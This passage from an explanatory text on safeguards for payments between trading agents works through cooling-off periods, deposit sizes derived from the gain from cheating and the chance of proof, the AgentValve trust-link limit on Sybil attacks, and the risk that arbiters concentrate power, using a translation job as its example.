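A cooling-off period lets the buyer cancel within a fixed time, say 14 days, during which the seller can't withdraw the money. It works well for errors that show quickly, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong address or an empty file. It won't help with a mistranslated safety warning that a customer discovers six months later. A dishonest buyer of a translation can also copy it and cancel before the period ends, unless an arbiter hears the translator's objection.

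One version avoids most of the abuse by delaying only the first payment to each new payee. An honest translator waits only once for each customer, while an attacker who changes names to escape a bad record has to wait again under each new name.

### How large a deposit deters cheating

The rule for sellers' stakes, the gain from cheating divided by the chance of proof, also sets the size of a deposit. To derive it, let *G* be the seller's gain from cheating, *D* the deposit, and *p* the probability that the fraud is proved. If the seller keeps *G* even when it loses the deposit, cheating earns it on average

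*G* − *pD*

This is zero or less if

*D* ≥ *G* / *p*

For a gain of $1,000 and a 25% chance of proof, the deposit has to be at least $4,000. At that amount, the cheat gains $1,000 every time and loses $4,000 one time in four, so its average profit is zero. If the money is still in escrow, a cheat who loses the case also loses the gain. Its average profit is then (1 − *p*)*G* − *pD*, and the required deposit falls to $3,000.

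The right value of *G* depends on what the seller would earn honestly. A competent translator with costs of $400 would make $600 honestly, so cheating gains it only another $400, and a deposit of $1,600 is enough. A fraudster who can't translate would earn nothing honestly, so cheating gains it the full $1,000. The manufacturer can't tell which one it is dealing with, so it has to ask both for $4,000.

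This is a heavy burden on honest sellers. A translator who takes 20 jobs a month and waits two months to get each deposit back has $160,000 tied up. An established company may be able to afford that, but a capable newcomer probably can't. If the arbiter also wrongly takes the deposit in 1% of honest jobs, the translator loses an average of $40 per job and will raise prices to cover the loss.

The translator can't save money by using one deposit for several jobs at once. If $4,000 backs ten jobs worth $1,000 each, a translator who cheats on all ten can take $10,000 and lose at most $4,000. The system that holds the deposit must therefore reserve it for one job at a time.

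Better checking reduces the deposit. If a reader examines pages that the buyer picks at random after delivery, and this raises the chance of proof to 80%, a deposit of $1,250 is enough. Splitting the job into parts also reduces the deposit. With $100 at stake in each part and a 25% chance of proof, the translator needs only $400, and it can reuse that $400 for all ten parts if the arbiter settles each one before the next begins. If complaints can arrive later, the deposit has to cover every part that is still open to challenge.

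### Limiting an attacker by its contacts

AgentValve caps the total an attacker can take under all its names. It lets payments through only along links with enough unused trust. Suppose the manufacturer trusts a printer and a packaging supplier with $50 each, and each of them trusts an attacker with $10. No other honest participant has a link to the attacker.

| Event | Trust that leads to the attacker's names |
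|---|---|
| Start | $10 + $10 = $20 |
| The attacker adds 10,000 names that trust one another with $1,000 each | $20 |
| The manufacturer pays one of the names $15 | $20, of which $5 is still available |
| The manufacturer then reports bad work | $5 |
| Or it reports nothing before the deadline | $20 |
| Or it reports good work | $35 |

Honest agents together have at most $20 at risk at the start, because every payment to the attacker's names has to use one of the two links. While the $15 payment is open, the system reserves that much trust, so a second name can't use it.

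Zhang and colleagues compared this limit with two ordinary rules, one that adds up good reviews and one that adds up the value of reviewed sales. Either rule would have let 10,000 false names receive 10,000 times as much as one, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same.

The limit caps how much a buyer can lose at any one time, but not its total losses over time, as the last three rows of the table show. If the manufacturer can't read Japanese and reports that a worthless translation is good, its report adds trust equal to the payment. If it pays the maximum and is satisfied each time, the limit rises from $20 to $40, then to $80. Even if the manufacturer never gives feedback, the attacker can take another $20 after every deadline. AgentValve protects buyers well against sellers that disappear, but poorly against bad work that nobody recognises.

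A newcomer without contacts can buy its first trust from a trust root, an agent that the system assumes to be honest. It pays a nonrefundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust. A fraudster who pays $20 to steal $20 therefore gains nothing unless the victim fails to notice. An honest newcomer would have to pay $1,000 to qualify for the manual at once, so it would do better to pay a small fee, accept small jobs and build up trust from good reports.

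The system blocks more trade when agents have fewer links. Zhang and colleagues built one network from real Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. In this network, 44% of the sampled payments had no route that could carry them, and the system accepted half of the sampled payments under the most generous route limits. In artificial networks with six links per agent, it accepted nearly all payments when they were allowed up to ten steps and at least two routes. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

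Dishonest buyers can attack the system too. A buyer that pays honest sellers to gain trust can then make payments through them and report bad work, which destroys trust along the whole route. If routes have at most ten steps, each dollar the buyer has paid to honest agents lets it destroy at most nine dollars of trust between them. A buyer can also tie up trust by making a payment and leaving it unresolved until the deadline. These attacks are possible because AgentValve accepts the buyer's verdict instead of using a judge.

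### Does an arbiter bring back central control?

Escrow and deposits both need someone to decide whether the work was good enough. That may seem incompatible with an open environment, which is supposed to have no one with authority over every participant.

An arbiter has much less power than the owner of a closed system. It can award the money that the two sides deposited with it, but it can't read the translator's logs or shut down or repair the translator's agent. Its power comes from the two sides' agreement and ends with the job. The manufacturer and the translator can choose a different arbiter for their next job, and other traders can choose their own.

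But traders are likely to end up with only a few arbiters, because an arbiter also needs a reason to be honest. Suppose a translator offers an arbiter $500 to approve a worthless manual, and there is a 25% chance that the bribe becomes public. By the formula for deposits, the arbiter must stand to lose at least $2,000 if it is exposed. If it makes $20 on each case, that means losing about 100 future cases. Only an established arbiter has that much business to lose, so careful traders will prefer one, which makes it even harder for new arbiters to start.

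A dominant arbiter can effectively exclude traders from the market. If every serious buyer insists on using it, a translator whose cases it refuses to hear loses access to those buyers, even though no rule forbids the translator to trade. AgentValve's trust roots could gain similar power, since newcomers without contacts depend on them. In both cases, an agent could join the network and still be unable to get profitable work.

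Several arbiters could vote on each case, but traders would need identity checks to be sure that no single owner controls them all, and whoever issues the identities becomes another authority. The practical safeguard is to keep other arbiters available and to keep records of deposits and past decisions in a form that traders can take with them if they switch.

The manufacturer may not need an arbiter for a $1,000 job. It can cap the total, pay in ten stages of $100, and hire someone who reads Japanese to check a few pages from each stage. The reader only advises the manufacturer whether to continue and can't withhold or release the translator's money. The manufacturer accepts that it might lose one or two payments. On a $100,000 contract, each of the ten payments would be $10,000, so an arbiter's fee would be easier to justify.
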